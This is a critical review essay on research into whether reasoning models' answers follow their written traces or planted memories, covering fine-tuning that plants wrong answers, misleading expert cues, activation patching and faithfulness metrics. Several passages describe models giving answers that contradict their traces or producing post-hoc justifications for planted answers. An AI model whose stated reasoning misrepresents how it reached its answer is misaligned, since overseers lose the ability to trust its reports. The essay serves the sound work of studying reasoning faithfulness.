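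The two conflict scores for R1-Qwen-7B may also have been swapped by mistake. If the cue had scored 55.2% and the planted answer 12.1%, the model would show the same pattern as R1-Llama-8B and be closer to its own result in mathematics, where the cue scored much higher. Nothing in the paper indicates a misprint, but this row is too odd to support much of an argument.

Even so, the conflict condition provides the best evidence in the table that memory can override a finished trace. The original model wrote the trace before anyone planted an answer, and the trace's last sentence points to a different answer. When the fine-tuned model gives the planted answer anyway, the change has to come from the weights, because there is no new trace. Even with the two R1-Qwen-7B scores swapped, each of the four models did this on between 9% and 19% of questions. A few matches could be coincidence, since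 GPT-5-mini may have picked common mistakes, but free-form answers seldom match a particular wrong phrase by chance.

These are also contradictions in a fairly strict sense, because neither the original reasoning nor the cue supports the answer. But they were produced by planting answers in the model, so their frequency can't be used to estimate how often ordinary memories have the same effect.

### Whether the two influences reinforce each other

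Every model scored higher with both perturbations aimed at the same answer than with either one alone. Wang and colleagues call this synergy and infer that a model becomes more confident when both routes lead to the same answer. But two independent influences would also have a larger effect together, because the planted answer may still change the model's response to a question when the cue doesn't.

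Under independence, the share of questions that survive both is the share that survive the planted answer multiplied by the share that survive the cue. The expected success rate is therefore:

expected rate = 1 − (1 − T-PSR) × (1 − R-PSR)

For R1-Llama-8B, this gives 1 − 0.680 × 0.437 = 0.703. Wang and colleagues don't make this comparison; the expected rates below are calculated here from their published scores.

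| Model | Expected if independent | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.703 | 0.652 | −0.051 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.747 | 0.772 | +0.025 |
| Phi4-mini | 0.414 | 0.431 | +0.017 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.298 | 0.340 | +0.042 |

One model is below the expected rate and three are above it, and the average difference is less than one percentage point. If each run covered all 400 questions, sampling error alone would typically produce differences of around three points. The table therefore gives no good evidence of synergy. The rates are about what we would expect if the cue and the planted answer each had a separate chance to change the answer.

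The conflict condition supports the same conclusion. If agreement between the two routes made a model more confident, aiming both at one wrong answer should displace more original answers than aiming them at two different ones. With different targets, the cued and planted shares sum to 0.639, 0.673, 0.530 and 0.370, in the order of the table. These totals average 0.553, compared with 0.549 for a shared target. In Phi4-mini, different targets displaced considerably more answers than a shared one did (0.530 against 0.431).

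A near match with independence counts slightly against the idea of direct competition. Suppose the cue and the planted answer both add to the score of the same wrong answer before softmax turns scores into probabilities. If the right answer starts 4 points ahead, the wrong one has a probability of about 2%. A push of 2 points from either source raises this to 12%. Both pushes together close the gap and raise it to 50%, whereas independence would predict about 22%. Direct competition of this kind should therefore produce the wrong answer more often than independence predicts when both influences are present, but the four models show little sign of this.

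Differences between questions could be hiding a reinforcing effect. Either perturbation might change the answers a model is barely confident of, while neither changes some others. This overlap lowers the joint rate. In the extreme case, if the cue changed R1-Llama-8B's answer to every question where the planted answer did, the joint rate would be only 0.563. A real reinforcing effect and a large overlap could cancel out, leaving a joint rate that makes the two perturbations look independent.

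Qwen3-8B is the only model whose total suggests reinforcement. Its joint rate of 0.340 is higher than the sum of its two separate rates, 0.324. Without reinforcement, the joint rate can't exceed that sum, even if the perturbations affect entirely different questions. But the excess is about six questions out of 400, and rerunning the model could easily produce a difference that large.

The separate T-PSR isn't quite the right baseline for any of these calculations, because it comes from runs with new traces. A cleaner comparison would give the fine-tuned model its original trace without a cue, so that the cue was the only difference from the combined run. Questions would then show synergy if the model kept its original answer under either perturbation alone but changed it under both. Counting them requires results for each question, which the published averages don't include.

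## What the main experiment does and does not establish

Whether or not the two influences reinforce each other, the combined run supports the modest claim that changing a model's weights can change its final answer even when the text before the answer is held fixed. Wang and colleagues go further: they treat R-PSR and T-PSR as signs of how much a model reasons and how much it retrieves, infer that both processes operate at once, and offer this as an explanation for contradictions that nobody induced. Each of these steps needs its own support. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or direct criticism of the experiment, so the objections below are based on the paper's own design and numbers.

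### What it means when a model resists the cue

Two models that each give the cued answer on 20% of questions have the same R-PSR, even if the trace determines the answer in one and hardly matters in the other. The first model might work out its answers in the trace and rarely change them because of an expert's unsupported opinion. The second might get its answers from the question and its weights, making little use of anything in the trace, including the cue.

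Wang and colleagues read a low R-PSR as confidence in the original reasoning, but it could also mean that the model was ignoring its trace, which they don't test. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the steps in open models' traces had "minimal causal impact" on answers to benchmark mathematics questions. R-PSR is also lowest in mathematics and logic. The study's finding means that a sentence in a trace can fail to affect the answer for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. It doesn't mean that models ignore whole traces, because a step can have little impact when another step repeats its work.

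The score is harder to interpret because every test question is one the model originally got right. If the model also has the right answer stored in its weights, its memory and its trace support the same option. The cue-only run leaves that memory intact, so a model that has reasoned its way to A and then receives a cue for B may stay with A because of its trace or its memory. A low R-PSR could even reflect strong retrieval. The free-form results for Qwen3-8B fit this account, because the cue succeeded more often after fine-tuning had planted a different wrong answer.

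A model can also resist the cue by solving the problem again in its reply. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) compared letting a model write freely after a trace with making it complete a fixed phrase such as "Thus, the answer is". With an intact trace, the two methods gave nearly identical accuracy. With no trace, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46.33% of the problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, when it could write freely, and OLMo-3.1-32B solved 28.33%. Both scored zero when they had to complete the phrase, so their correct answers when writing freely evidently came from reasoning in the reply.

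Wang and colleagues extract answers from generated text, so the model could still do this kind of fresh reasoning as it writes. The effect is probably smaller in their experiment, because the trace is complete apart from the added sentence. To separate the possibilities, researchers could delete the trace, make the model complete a fixed phrase and check whether its answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model's resistance to the cue would be poor evidence that it relied on its trace.

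Results for R1-Qwen-7B show that R-PSR can mislead when read alone. In the conflict condition, further reinforcement learning on mathematics and logic questions cut the model's rate of cued answers from 76.2% to 35.6%, which Wang and colleagues would count as a shift toward reasoning. The combined rate of cued and planted answers, both wrong, fell from 82.1% to 58.7%, so the model did become harder to mislead. But the rate of planted answers rose from 5.9% to 23.1%, which is hard to describe as a weaker influence of memory.

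### A cue that contains no reasoning

The expert's opinion in the cue comes with no reasons and doesn't mention the subject of the question. A model that follows it is deferring to an authority, much as it might defer to a user who hints at an answer.

A cue that makes a claim about the subject would test reasoning better than the expert's opinion, which lets the model copy the answer letter. For the question about where the Krebs cycle takes place, experimenters could insert the false statement that the cycle's enzymes are in the intermembrane space. The model would then have to draw an inference, if only a short one, to reach the wrong option.

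Wang and colleagues defend the cue as a simple but effective way to test how much the answer depends on the reasoning. They add the cue at the end of the trace, and a model might follow it just because it comes last, so they also tried placing it at the beginning. The table gives the resulting R-PSR.

| Model | Cue at the beginning | Cue at the end | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
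| R1-Llama-8B | 60.2% | 66.5% | 6.3 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 63.4% | 69.8% | 6.4 |
| Phi4-mini | 43.1% | 44.1% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3% | 25.3% | 2.0 |

They conclude that position has little effect. The cue had a slightly stronger effect at the end in all four models, but most of its effect clearly doesn't depend on coming last. They add that conclusions normally come at the end of a trace anyway, and that models often give the planted answer despite a cue in the last position, which wouldn't happen if they simply favored recent text.

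But the same table strengthens the objection about authority. When the cue comes first, the model's entire original argument follows it, normally ending with the right answer. R1-Llama-8B still gave the cued answer on 60.2% of questions, going against the argument and its conclusion because of one unsupported sentence near the top. R-PSR therefore seems to measure the weight a model gives to an asserted answer, wherever it appears in the trace, more than the weight it gives to reasoning.

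Many of those responses meet the usual definition of a contradiction, even though the experimenters hadn't altered the model's memory. Ordinary memory is an unlikely cause, since the experimenters chose the cued answer and the model had originally answered correctly. Evidently, a sentence elsewhere in the context can make an answer contradict its trace without retrieval from memory.

### Whether both mechanisms act on the same question

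Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that reasoning and retrieval operate simultaneously. However, their scores are averages over questions, and an average can suggest that the two compete even if only one of them determines each answer. Suppose that memory alone determines the answer to 40 questions out of 100 and the trace alone determines the other 60. Planting would succeed on 40% and the cue on 60%. With conflicting targets, the answers would again split 40 to 60.

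Wang and colleagues don't compare the cue-only run with the conflict run, but the published numbers for the two are evidence against this simple mixture. Both runs use the same question, the same original trace and presumably the same cue, and differ only in the weights. If the text alone settled a question, changing the weights would make no difference, and if memory alone settled it, the cue would fail in both runs. Under the mixture, the cue should therefore have the same success rate in both runs.

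On the free-form questions, R1-Llama-8B's rate fell from 56.3% to 45.8%. So on at least 10.5% of questions, the cue determined the answer under the original weights but no longer did after planting. Those answers depended on both the text and the weights. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 17.9% to 27.7%, so on at least 9.8% of questions the cue succeeded only after the weights changed, and those answers also depended on both. Both changes are about three times the typical sampling error for 400 questions. Phi4-mini's rate barely moved, but these are net changes, so gains on some questions could have cancelled losses on others. R1-Qwen-7B's rate fell from 64.2% to 12.1%, and it would still have fallen by nine points if the paper swapped that model's two conflict scores by mistake.

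This is reasonable evidence that the text and the weights can both affect the answer to the same question, but weaker evidence that they do so together in a single response. Planting might change a question from one where the trace alone determines the answer to one where memory alone does. Training on wrong answers might also have changed how readily the model defers to an expert, which would change how often the cue succeeds even if memory of the particular question played no role.

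Repeated sampling wouldn't fully resolve whether both sources influence each response. If a model gave the cued answer in 60 runs out of 100 and the planted one in 40, it might have followed a single source each time, or each source might have raised the score of its own answer in every run, with softmax turning those scores into a 60–40 split. Wang and colleagues partly answer this mixture objection by tracking the scores of two competing answers from step to step within individual responses.

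### Planted answers that agree with their traces

The poster by Wang and colleagues presents the inconsistency between a model's trace and its final answer as a puzzle. Their experiment induces changes of answer instead of looking for the causes of contradictions that occur naturally, so it can't show how many of those come from memory.

The experiment also underrepresents the responses most likely to contain a natural contradiction, because it uses only questions that a model originally answered correctly. Ovalle and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both found more inconsistency among wrong answers.

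The new trace also supports many of the successful planted answers, so these cases aren't contradictions. The post-hoc explanation rate (PER) counts such cases, including the Krebs cycle response. The options were (A) the mitochondrial matrix, (B) the inner membrane, (C) the outer membrane and (D) the intermembrane space, and R1-Qwen-7B originally chose A because the enzymes are in the matrix.

After fine-tuning had planted D, the model wrote that the cycle takes place in the intermembrane space because most reactions of the electron transport chain, a later stage of respiration, take place there too. That premise is false. Later in the trace, the model mentioned the matrix, allowed that some steps of the cycle might happen there, checked its conclusion and settled on D. Its final answer was also D. The table shows how this response and four other possible ones would count in the scores.

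| Trace concludes | Final answer | Counts in T-PSR | Counts in PER | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (planted) | D | Yes | Yes | No |
| A (correct) | D | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nothing | D | Yes | No | No |
| D | A | No | No | Yes |
| A | A | No | No | No |

The actual response belongs in the top row. If T-PSR were 30% and PER 25%, contradictions in favor of the planted answer would make up at most 5% of responses, the difference between the two. This difference doesn't count the fourth row, in which planting changed the trace's conclusion but the model still gives the right answer. Wang and colleagues plot PER against model size and report that it is much higher in distilled models, but they don't give the values in the text, so readers can't calculate the difference precisely.

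They argue that a final answer that matches the planted one, whatever the trace says, is strong evidence of direct retrieval. That holds for the second row of the table, where the trace points to a different answer, but it's much less clear for the top row. There, the model may have chosen D first and then generated reasons for it, which is what "post-hoc" implies. Or planting may have corrupted a fact about the Krebs cycle that the model then used in its reasoning, in which case memory affected the answer through the trace.

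The Krebs example fits either account. The original trace had also wrongly placed some of the cycle's reactions in the intermembrane space before settling on the matrix, so the model had already partly accepted the planted option. This is probably common in the multiple-choice experiment, where the planted answer was the original model's second choice.

Another of their examples looks more like the defense of a conclusion fixed in advance. The question asks which employee right is protected by "occupational health, safety and environmental regulations". Before fine-tuning, R1-Llama-8B chose the answer this wording strongly suggests, healthy and safe working conditions. After fine-tuning had planted "work-life balance" as the answer, the model argued that such regulations fit flexible hours and remote work, and that the question might be about a more specific or recent issue than physical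 safety. A false memory about employment law wouldn't easily explain such a strained reading of the question. In both examples, though, the trace and the answer agree.

### Whether a planted answer is like an ordinary memory

To draw conclusions about memory, Wang and colleagues needed to show that fine-tuning had changed what the model remembered and little else. They chose fine-tuning because specialised editing methods, such as the one Meng and colleagues used to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, change simple facts with a subject and a relation, and exam questions often don't have that form. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning edited facts about as well as the specialised methods. This supports using fine-tuning to change answers, but doesn't show that the model stores or recalls new answers in the same way as old ones.

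The first check, called efficacy, was whether the fine-tuned model gave the planted answer without a reasoning trace. The model had to complete the phrase "The correct answer is (" directly after the question. It gave the planted answer on 87.5% to 97.5% of questions, depending on the subject, so planting worked on the questions' original wording.

For each subject, they then had GPT-5-mini paraphrase 50 questions on which planting had succeeded, to test whether the association survived a change of wording. In the March 2026 revision of the paper, the success rates for the paraphrased questions are identical to those for the original wording in all eleven sets of questions, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Most of the values are also impossible for 50 questions, since a rate of 97.5% would require 48.75 successes. Every value is possible for 40 questions, so the table may repeat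 the earlier one by mistake. Until there is a corrected table, there are no reliable numbers to support the claim that planted answers survive paraphrasing.

That check would be more useful if it also changed the order of the options. In the multiple-choice experiment, the model could learn to associate the Krebs question with the letter D instead of with the intermembrane space, and a paraphrase that kept the options in place wouldn't reveal this. The free-form questions avoid the problem because they have no lettered options, and planting still succeeded on 9.5% to 32.0% of them when the model wrote a new trace.

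In the last check, locality, Wang and colleagues looked for damage to unrelated knowledge. They trained a model on wrong answers to mathematics and logic questions only, then tested it on all the other subjects.

| | Accuracy before planting | Accuracy after planting |
|---|---|---|
| Without a trace | 26.1% | 26.3% |
| With a trace | 71.3% | 71.6% |

Most of these questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. Without a trace, the model scores 26.1%, barely above that, so planting could have badly damaged its direct recall without moving the score. The result with a trace is more reassuring, because an accuracy of 71.3% had plenty of room to fall. It suggests that fine-tuning on one field left the model's general ability in other fields intact. But the check doesn't cover other questions in the same field, or whether fine-tuning changed how much the model relies on its memory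 rather than its trace.

A more basic problem is that, without a trace, the model gave planted answers about 90% of the time but correct answers from its ordinary memory only 26.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. If this accurately measures its ordinary memory, the planted answers were stored far more strongly than almost anything else the model had memorized, and on most questions the trace had little correct memory to compete with. T-PSR would then measure the effect of exceptionally strong memories.

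The low figure may be partly due to the prompt. The ordinary language models that Mehrafarin and Konstas tested got about half their answers right without a trace, though on different tasks. A reasoning model that normally writes hundreds of words first may do badly when it has to answer at once. In the AIME results, accuracy without a trace also depended heavily on the prompt, but that was because one format left room to reason. The 26.1% figure may therefore understate what the model can recall. If so, the gap between planted and ordinary memories would be narrower, but the test used to confirm planting would also be a poor measure of ordinary recall.

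Ordinary memories also have more support from related knowledge than planted answers do. A model's training data probably included many texts that connect the Krebs cycle with the mitochondrial matrix, particular enzymes and the rest of respiration. The planted answer comes from eight passes over a single question and answer. Asking the fine-tuned model where the cycle's enzymes are, or what happens in the matrix, would show whether planting had changed its knowledge of the subject or only its response to that question.

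Conflicts of roughly the kind that Wang and colleagues create also occur naturally, so experimenters may not need to plant anything to study them. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) find that a reasoning model forms a preliminary guess as soon as it receives a problem, and that this guess can conflict with the systematic reasoning that follows. They identify such guesses as a key trigger of overthinking, in which the model adds redundant steps to its trace, but they do not describe contradictory answers as a consequence.

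A more direct test of the original puzzle would record a model's answers without a trace, then check whether they match its final answers in cases where the final answer contradicts the trace. Suppose that on a question with four options, the trace concludes B, the answer recorded without a trace was C, and the final answer is not B. If the final answer were picked at random from the other three options, it would be C about a third of the time. If retrieval causes most contradictions, it should be C much more often.

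## Where in the network the choice between trace and memory shows

Wang and colleagues examined individual attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier tokens, to learn how the network combines the trace with information stored in its weights. Final answers can show that both had an effect, but not how the network combined them. The approach builds on studies of a simpler conflict, in which a fact stored in a language model's weights contradicts one in its prompt.

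### Memory against context in factual recall

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, told models that the capital of Poland was London, then asked for the capital of Poland. A model that answered "Warsaw" had used its memory, and one that answered "London" had followed the prompt. They made about 63,000 such prompts by pairing 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals. Pythia models answered from memory more often when they were larger and when the country was common in their training data.

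To find the heads responsible, Yu and colleagues calculated how much each head added directly to the logits of the two cities. One head in layer 15 of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model consistently added more to the logit of the remembered capital. When they reversed its contribution by multiplying its value vectors, the information it passes on, by −0.7, answers taken from the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2% and remembered ones fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the head raised remembered answers only to 50%.

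However, this head did not control the use of memory in general. The words it promoted most strongly were mostly geographical, and the same intervention failed on a broader collection of facts, where the model gave fewer answers from either memory or the prompt and more that matched neither.

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favored the false completion, "Google", in 96% of 10,000 cases. The attention heads that worked against it attended to the word "Google" and lowered its logit, but did little to raise the logit of "Apple". Two heads accounted for about 70% of the opposition to the false answer. Multiplying their attention to that word by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the same change to three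 heads raised it from 30% to 50%. A network can therefore give the remembered answer because it suppresses the alternative in the prompt, without any stronger recall.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in both models but had much less success with Llama 3.1 8B, where changing the most influential heads raised true answers only from 15% to 22%. They also found that the wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the heads did. When they turned the second sentence into a question, GPT-2 gave the true answer about half the time without any intervention. Changing the two GPT-2 heads worked best on questions about products, whose names often include the maker's, as in the Nintendo DS Lite.

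These results are a reason for caution about R1-Llama-8B, the model that Wang and colleagues examined most closely, because it is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. All three studies also used a single false statement as the context in their prompts, rather than a reasoning trace. Such a statement is more like a misleading cue than like several hundred words of argument.

### Predicting the outcome from one head at a time

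In each run of their main experiment, Wang and colleagues recorded the final activation vector of every attention head. For each head, they trained a separate logistic regression classifier to predict from that vector alone whether the model would give the wrong answer they had aimed for. Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and converts it into a probability.

They scored each classifier by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". Suppose we pick one run in which the perturbation succeeded and one in which it failed, both at random. Ignoring ties, the AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks them correctly:

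AUC = P(score of a random success > score of a random failure)

A classifier that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two failures score 0.6 and 0.2, the success scores higher in three of the four success-failure pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC is useful when one outcome is rare. In the conflict condition, R1-Qwen-7B gave the planted answer to only 5.9% of the mathematics questions, so a classifier that always predicted failure would be right 94% of the time, but its AUC would be 0.5.

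Wang and colleagues also used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the runs into five parts, trained each head's classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. A head therefore couldn't get a high score just because its classifier had memorized the training runs.

The most predictive heads were in the middle of the network. They were in layers 12 to 16 of R1-Llama-8B, which has 32 layers, layers 15 to 20 of R1-Qwen-7B, and layers 12 to 18 of Phi4-mini. In the last two models, the locations changed little between the mathematics and science questions. They were also similar whether the researchers had added a cue, planted an answer or done both.

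Wang and colleagues call these layers a "critical control locus", where the model determines whether to follow the trace or use a retrieved answer. A high AUC doesn't establish this, because it only means that a head's activations contain information related to the outcome. Confidence could also explain why the experiments gave similar results. An answer the model is barely confident in should be easier to change by any method, so a head that tracks confidence would predict success in every experiment even if it didn't control the answer.

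### Moving activations between the original and fine-tuned models

Wang and colleagues used activation patching on R1-Llama-8B to test whether the heads affect the answer. They used mathematics and logic questions for which the original model gave the right answer and the fine-tuned model gave the planted one. They selected the 5% of heads with the highest AUC, about 51 of the model's 1,024, and copied their activations from one model's run to the other's. For comparison, they did the same with randomly selected heads.

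| Activations moved | Result counted | High-AUC heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| From original to fine-tuned model | Original answer returns | 87.2% | 5.3% |
| From fine-tuned to original model | Planted answer appears | 89.5% | 2.1% |

The effects are large in both directions, which shows that these heads influence the answer rather than merely track confidence. Wang and colleagues conclude that the heads directly control the competition between reasoning and retrieval. But patching shows only that some difference between the two runs affects the answer through these heads. It doesn't identify which difference, and the runs may differ in several ways.

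When Meng and colleagues traced facts through GPT-2, the weights were the same in every run and only the input changed. Here the weights differ, and because each model normally writes its own trace in this condition, the traces may differ too. For the Krebs cycle question, R1-Qwen-7B's original trace concluded A and its new trace concluded D. If the same thing happened in the patched runs, at least three accounts would fit the table:

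- The heads carry the planted answer from the weights to the reply. Replacing their activations removes D.
- The heads carry the conclusion of whichever trace the model has just written. Replacing their activations substitutes the original trace's A for the new trace's D.
- The heads control how much weight the model gives to memory and to the trace. Replacing their activations changes that balance.

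Only the third account describes a choice between two sources. The second would be ruled out if the trace was identical in both runs, but Wang and colleagues don't say whether it was, or which token positions they patched.

Patching activations between questions could distinguish arbitration from the other two. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives its planted answer, D, to one question. On a second question the planted answer is B, but the model follows its trace and answers A. Researchers could copy the heads' activations from the first run into the second. If the second answer changed to D, the heads would be carrying a particular answer. If it changed to B, they would be carrying something closer to an instruction to use memory, whatever the memory contained.

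The random heads are also a lenient comparison. The high-AUC heads are concentrated in layers 12 to 16, but a random 51 heads from the whole network would include only about eight from those layers. If most information about the answer passes through the middle layers, random heads will have little effect even if the high-AUC heads are no different from others in the same layers. Random heads from those layers would be a stricter test.

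The percentages apply to one model, one field and only the questions on which planting worked. They also combine answers that contradicted the trace with answers that the trace supported, so it is unclear how many of the 87.2% were repaired contradictions.

### Following two answers through the trace

A third kind of evidence comes from measuring the logits of two answers as the trace grows. Wang and colleagues took traces that fine-tuned models had written themselves and split each one into steps at the blank lines. They gave the model the question and the first step, appended "The correct answer is (", and recorded the logits of the planted answer and the original, correct one. They repeated the measurement after adding each further step, until the trace was complete.

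How likely one answer is relative to the other depends only on the gap between their logits. If the logit of the original answer, A, is two points below that of the planted answer, D, then A is about a seventh as likely as D, and if it is two points above, A is about seven times as likely.

Wang and colleagues plot four responses, which show two patterns. In two responses, which they call reasoning-dominant, the planted answer's logit starts high and declines steadily, while the original answer's logit rises and overtakes it. In the other two, which they call retrieval-dominant, the planted answer's logit stays higher throughout.

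The experiment's design almost guaranteed parts of these patterns. The planted answer should start high because the fine-tuning trained the model to give it, and the researchers had used the same appended phrase to confirm that it did. The winner should also be ahead by the end, since the cases are sorted by which answer won. We mainly learn from the plots how the scores change in between.

In the reasoning-dominant cases, the change is good evidence that both influences can act in a single response. The weights stay the same throughout and initially favor the planted answer, but the text of the trace gradually reverses the model's preference. This partly answers the objection that memory might settle some questions and the trace others, without the two ever competing on the same question.

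The retrieval-dominant cases are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues take the planted answer's constant lead as a sign that retrieval overrides the reasoning. That would be right if the trace supported A and the model still preferred D. But if the trace supported D, as it did in the Krebs cycle example, there would be no conflicting reasoning to override, and the logits could look the same. The conclusion of each trace would distinguish these cases, but the plots don't include it. Four selected responses also don't show how common either pattern is.

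### How answers draw on the trace

Zhang and colleagues looked for heads that bring information from the trace into the answer. They analyzed about 100 responses per dataset from each of three distilled models and ranked the heads by the amount of attention from the answer's tokens to the trace. Most of the top ten in each model were in the middle layers. The team named these heads reasoning-focus heads.

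In many of the mathematics responses, these heads attended to the beginning of the trace as the model began its reply, then moved through the trace in order as the reply continued. They often stopped near a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model had finished a solution and begun to check it. A few heads in early layers also gave the trace a lot of attention but spread it almost evenly, so the amount probably reflects only the trace's length.

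The reasoning-focus heads overlapped little with what other researchers call "retrieval heads". Those heads find information in a long context and are unrelated to retrieval from memory, which is what Wang and colleagues mean by "retrieval".

A mistake in a trace can carry over into the final answer. In one example, R1-Qwen-1.5B had to simplify 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r) to the form Ar² + Br + C. It worked out the correct constant, −24, early in its trace but later wrote that C was 0. At that point, a reasoning-focus head was attending strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ is just 0 and can be ignored, so the model may have confused the missing r³ term with the constant. The final answer, 6r² − 4r, was wrong because it repeated the trace's mistake, not because it contradicted the trace.

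Because attention alone doesn't prove influence, Zhang and colleagues also patched activations, using pairs of questions that differed in one condition. In one pair, the first question asked whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides, and the second asked the same about a hexagon. OpenAI's o1 generated 200 pairs. After the researchers removed those with unsuitable answers or overlong responses, R1-Qwen-7B had at most 67 pairs left, R1-Llama-8B had 59, and R1-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest model, had 22.

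The models wrote a trace and an answer for each question. The researchers gave both responses the same closing phrases and padded them to equal length, so that each token in one had a counterpart in the other. They then replaced the residual stream at a single token, such as the number in the trace's concluding phrase, with the one from the partner run. They repeated this at every layer. The written description is inconsistent with the plots about which run received the patch. In the plots and the scoring formula, it is the "corrupted" run, which is the hexagon run in this example.

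They measured the result by the logit difference (LD), which is the logit of one candidate answer minus that of the other. The normalised version expresses how far the patch moved the corrupted run toward the clean one:

normalised LD = (LD after patching − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a value of 1 means it closed the whole gap. In the pentagon example, patching the number in the trace raised the value to about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "highly effective in flipping the answer", but 0.5 is not always enough to flip it. If the clean run has a logit difference of 4 and the corrupted run has −4, a value of 0.5 leaves the two answers tied. If the corrupted run starts at −2 instead, the same value gives a difference of 1, and the answer flips. Zhang and colleagues report no success rate to compare with Wang and colleagues'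 87.2%.

The patch is still cleaner evidence of where the change came from. Both runs use the same weights, so the new information must come from the patched position in the trace. The remaining half of the gap presumably reflects what the patch did not change, including the question, the rest of the trace and the model's knowledge of hexagons.

The effect was stronger when the trace ended with the same "boxed" tag that appeared just before the number in the final answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the repeated tag activates induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Some of the trace's influence may therefore come from copying the number that followed the tag in the trace, which a model could do without using any of the earlier reasoning.

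### Whether the same heads do both jobs

The two studies found their most important heads at similar depths in the two models they have in common.

| Model | Heads that best predict the outcome (Wang and colleagues) | Heads that attend most to the trace (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | Layers 12–16 | Layers 8–16 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | Layers 15–20 | Layers 14–22 |

The layer ranges don't establish that the heads that read the trace also determine whether the model follows it. Layers 12 to 16 of R1-Llama-8B contain 160 heads, and Zhang and colleagues picked out only ten in the whole model, so the two studies could have found entirely different heads. A few matches would also be weak evidence. If all 51 of Wang and colleagues' selected heads were in those five layers, about a third of heads chosen at random from the same layers would match. Their plots sort the heads by score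 within each layer, so readers can't identify individual heads and compare them with the reasoning-focus heads.

The studies of factual recall offer another reason for doubt. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found that the heads with the largest direct effects on the true and false answers were in layers 27, 28 and 31, well after the layers that Wang and colleagues identified in a distilled model based on it. The two studies used different tasks and methods. A classifier can detect information in a head many layers before that information affects the output, whereas measuring direct contributions to the logits favors heads near the end of the network.

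The patching results of Zhang and colleagues suggest how both findings could be true. Replacing the number in the trace had less and less effect in later layers, while replacing the residual stream just before the final answer began to have more. By then, the information had apparently moved from the trace to the position where the model writes its answer. The middle layers may therefore supply the candidate answers, and later heads may strengthen one or suppress another, as they do in GPT-2. Patching the middle heads would then still change the answer, even if the choice between trace and memory happened in later layers.

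## Other methods for attributing an answer to its source

Attributing an answer to a source means claiming that the answer would have been different if the source had been. A model's answer y(x, z, m) can depend on the question x, the trace z, and the memory m stored in its weights. The trace made a difference if y(x, z, m) ≠ y(x, z′, m) for an altered trace z′, and memory made a difference if y(x, z, m) ≠ y(x, z, m′) for an altered memory m′. Because models sample their answers, researchers often compare probabilities over many runs instead of single answers.

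Misleading cues and planted answers are one way to supply z′ and m′, and patching attention heads makes the change inside the network. Other methods make other changes. They can replace the trace with an empty one, one with a new ending, or the one the model would have written if a single sentence had been different. The choice affects the result, because an answer can stay the same under one of these changes but not under another.

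### Changing the trace's conclusion

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, took finished traces and changed the endings so that each trace concluded with a wrong answer. In some runs they added only a statement that the wrong option was the most appropriate. In others, GPT-4o-mini wrote a plausible argument for it. They then collected two answers from the model, one after its usual explanation in the reply and one it had to give immediately.

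Draft reliance is the share of questions on which those two answers match. Draft-answer consistency is the share on which the final answer matches the altered conclusion:

draft reliance = E[1(M(x, T′, G) = M(x, T′, ∅))]

draft-answer consistency = E[1(A(M(x, T′)) = A(T′))]

T′ is the altered trace, G is the explanation in the reply, ∅ means no explanation, and A(·) extracts the answer from a text. The table gives results for the bare statement on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote the traces, so the models were continuing reasoning they had not written. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning.

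| Model | Draft reliance | Consistency, explanation first | Consistency, immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 41.90% | 23.12% | 76.78% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 67.31% | 24.29% | 46.69% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 67.66% | 17.41% | 40.47% |
| QwQ-32B | 87.37% | 17.32% | 11.69% |

R1-Qwen-7B followed the altered conclusion on about three quarters of the questions when it had to answer immediately, but on less than a quarter when it could explain first. Most of its departures from the trace's conclusion therefore seem to arise while it writes the reply.

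In one example, QwQ-32B answered a question about people in Tunisia in 2018 that had four percentages as options, and the altered trace ended by choosing B, 39%. When the model had to answer immediately, it chose B and then wrote that the other three options were inconsistent with the data. When it could explain first, it cited a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, wrote that 39% or higher was inconsistent with the data, and chose A, 24%. Both explanations are worded with equal confidence, so neither helps much in identifying the source of the answer it accompanies.

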